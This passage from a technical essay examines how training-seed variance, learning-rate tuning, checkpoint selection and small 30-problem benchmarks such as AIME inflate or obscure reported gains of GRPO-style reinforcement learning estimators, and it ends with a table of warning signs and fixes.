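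*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the training seed and found about twice as much variation as the error bar researchers usually quote. Standard deviations between runs are usually just under one point. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Zeng and colleagues' five runs with four attempts per task had a standard deviation of about 0.7 for both shrinkage and the leave-one-out mean. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, found 0.8 points in a study of 168 short training runs.

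If a method's score has a standard deviation of σ across runs, the difference between the mean scores of two methods with R runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/R). With σ = 0.7 points, a gain of one point is about two standard errors with four runs per method. A gain of half a point needs 16 runs per method to reach two standard errors.

Training both methods with the same seeds may reduce this noise. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds, although each method's scores varied by about half a point. But when the scores in Zeng and colleagues' table are paired in seed order, the gain from shrinkage with four attempts ranges from −0.6 to +2.5 points, so sharing seeds did not help there.

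Each method also needs its own learning rate, because a new estimator usually changes the size of the updates. Koyluoglu compared random task selection with a curriculum that favours tasks likely to give mixed results. The curriculum's average gain over random selection was 0.26 points at one shared learning rate, 1.31 points at twice that rate, and 0.64 points when each method used its best rate. With four tasks and four attempts per step, doubling the learning rate lowered the accuracy of random selection from 41.0% to 36.9%. An untuned baseline can therefore produce a larger gap than a better estimate would.

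### What each test can rule out

Passing the rate test may not make the gradient less noisy, because the baseline's error is at most 1/N of the average squared advantage when each attempt is left out of its own baseline. With two attempts, Zeng and colleagues cut baseline error by 39% but gradient error by only 12.5%. A less noisy gradient may not produce a better model either, because the gradient test covers one update from one policy, while training makes hundreds of updates that change what the learner samples next. Rahman and colleagues' constant baselines of 0 and 1 gave about the same accuracy, even though they differed fourfold in squared advantage at p = 0.2.

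Intermediate measures can mislead in task selection too. Koyluoglu's curriculum removed between 55% and 96% of the uniform groups in ten batch configurations. The share it removed had no correlation with the gain in accuracy, though with only ten configurations, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. The largest gain, 2.1 points, came where the curriculum removed 57% of uniform groups. Where it removed 96%, the gain was only 0.9 points.

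The tests are most useful for ruling out explanations. If an estimator fails the rate test, more accurate success rates can't be the reason the model improved. The estimator could still reduce gradient noise, as the clearly wrong baseline of 0.9 did for the toy learner. If it fails the gradient test, lower gradient noise at the tested policy isn't the reason, and the developer should look at the step size, clipping or the treatment of uniform groups. If it fails the training test, either there is no gain or the gain is too small to detect with that number of runs.

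In reinforcement learning, several papers proposed baselines that depend on the learner's action and reported that they greatly reduced variance. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) measured the variance directly in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* and found no reduction over ordinary baselines in the usual test environments. The earlier papers' published code differed from the methods they described, and those differences, rather than lower variance, explained the better scores.

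### Applying the tests to the discounted estimate

Kim and colleagues tested the discounted Beta–Bernoulli estimate (DBB) with a version of the rate test and a training test, but not a gradient test. Their four "independent runs" per method are evaluations of a single trained model, so the small p-values do not show that the method would win again after retraining. A gain can be much less significant with a different training seed, as in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), where the p-value was 0.0007 with the first seed and 0.090 with the second.

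The main gains are still probably larger than training noise. If the standard deviation of one run is 0.4 to 0.8 points, as in the studies above, the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is 0.6 to 1.1 points. DBB's gain over GRPO on mathematics is at least three times that for the smaller model (3.4 points) and at least twice that for the larger (2.3 points).

Kim and colleagues tried four values of λ and reported the best, using the same six benchmarks to choose it and to measure the gains, which makes the gains look somewhat too large. Even if all four values were equally good, the best of four runs would score about one standard deviation above their average. Averaging over all four values lowers the gain from 3.4 to 2.1 points for the smaller model and from 2.3 to 1.7 for the larger. These averages are a better guide for a developer who has not tuned λ, though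 they include λ = 1, which was clearly bad for the smaller model.

They also chose each method's best checkpoint using five of the six benchmarks. Koyluoglu found that a single run's score can move by two or three points between checkpoints, so the highest score may be partly luck. OlympiadBench, the sixth benchmark, wasn't used to choose checkpoints, and DBB still gained 3.8 and 2.0 points on it, so checkpoint selection doesn't explain the result. Choosing the best checkpoint can also understate a gain. In Zeng and colleagues' runs with four attempts, using each run's best checkpoint instead of its last would reduce shrinkage's lead from 1.0 to 0.8 points.

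Giving each method its own clipping range is fair if each gets the same amount of tuning. The clipping control described earlier tested GRPO and DBB with the same two ranges on the smaller model, but every method used the same learning rate.

*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) repeats training with three seeds and reports variation between training seeds separately from variation between evaluation seeds. In experiments on programming tasks, Koyluoglu chooses the learning rate on one set of problems and checks the result on two others. The curriculum beat random selection by 1.3 points on the first set. It was ahead by 1.0 points on one of the other sets and behind by 1.5 on the other, so the gain did not clearly carry over.

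### The error of a 30-problem test

Many of these comparisons use the AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), GRPO scored 8.89% on the 2024 AIME with a standard deviation of 1.92 points over three training runs, which means the runs solved three, three and two problems.

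Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a score into *prediction noise*, from the answers the model happens to give, and *data noise*, from the questions that happen to be in the test. Let m be the average success rate, s the variance of the true success rates across problems and u the average of p(1 − p), so that u + s = m(1 − m). With K attempts at each of 30 problems,

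variance of the score = u/(30K) + s/30

Suppose m is 0.3, s is 0.10 and u is 0.11. With one attempt per problem, the standard deviation is 8.4 points. With 32 attempts, prediction noise falls to 1.1 points but data noise stays at 5.8, for a total standard deviation of 5.9 points. A developer who only repeats the evaluation will see the prediction noise but not the data noise.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each and found that AIME scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations, but this reduces only prediction noise. The gains reported for several 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning were within the variation in their starting model's own scores.

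Comparing two models problem by problem removes much of the data noise, because the same problems tend to be hard for both. For a programming test with 164 problems and a model with a 50% success rate, Wang estimates that a difference must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many attempts per problem. Scaled to 30 problems, these thresholds become about 25 points and 5 to 9 points.

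When every benchmark counts equally, small tests can dominate the average. For Kim and colleagues' larger model, DBB's average gain over GRPO was 2.3 points, but 58% of that came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The gains on MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, which have many more problems, were 0.8, 0.1 and 2.0 points. The evidence that DBB helps this model is therefore weaker than the average gain suggests.

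### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Average error falls, but error on very hard tasks rises | The target is too high for those tasks | Use a separate target for them, or a lower weight |
| Fresh raw rates are repeatedly above the stored estimates | Old results lag behind the learner | Lower λ |
| Estimates improve, but gradient noise does not | The choice of tasks causes most of the noise | Use more tasks per step |
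| Gradient noise falls by much more than 1/N | The updates became shorter, or the comparison used two different models | Match the average length and use one frozen policy |
| The gain disappears after retuning | The new method was taking larger steps | Tune the learning rate and clipping equally for both methods |
| Tiny p-values from one training run | Only the evaluation seed varied | Train with several seeds |
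| Only the best checkpoint shows a gain | Lucky fluctuations | Average several late checkpoints, or choose on separate problems |
| Most of the gain comes from 30-problem tests | Data noise | Use larger tests and compare problem by problem |
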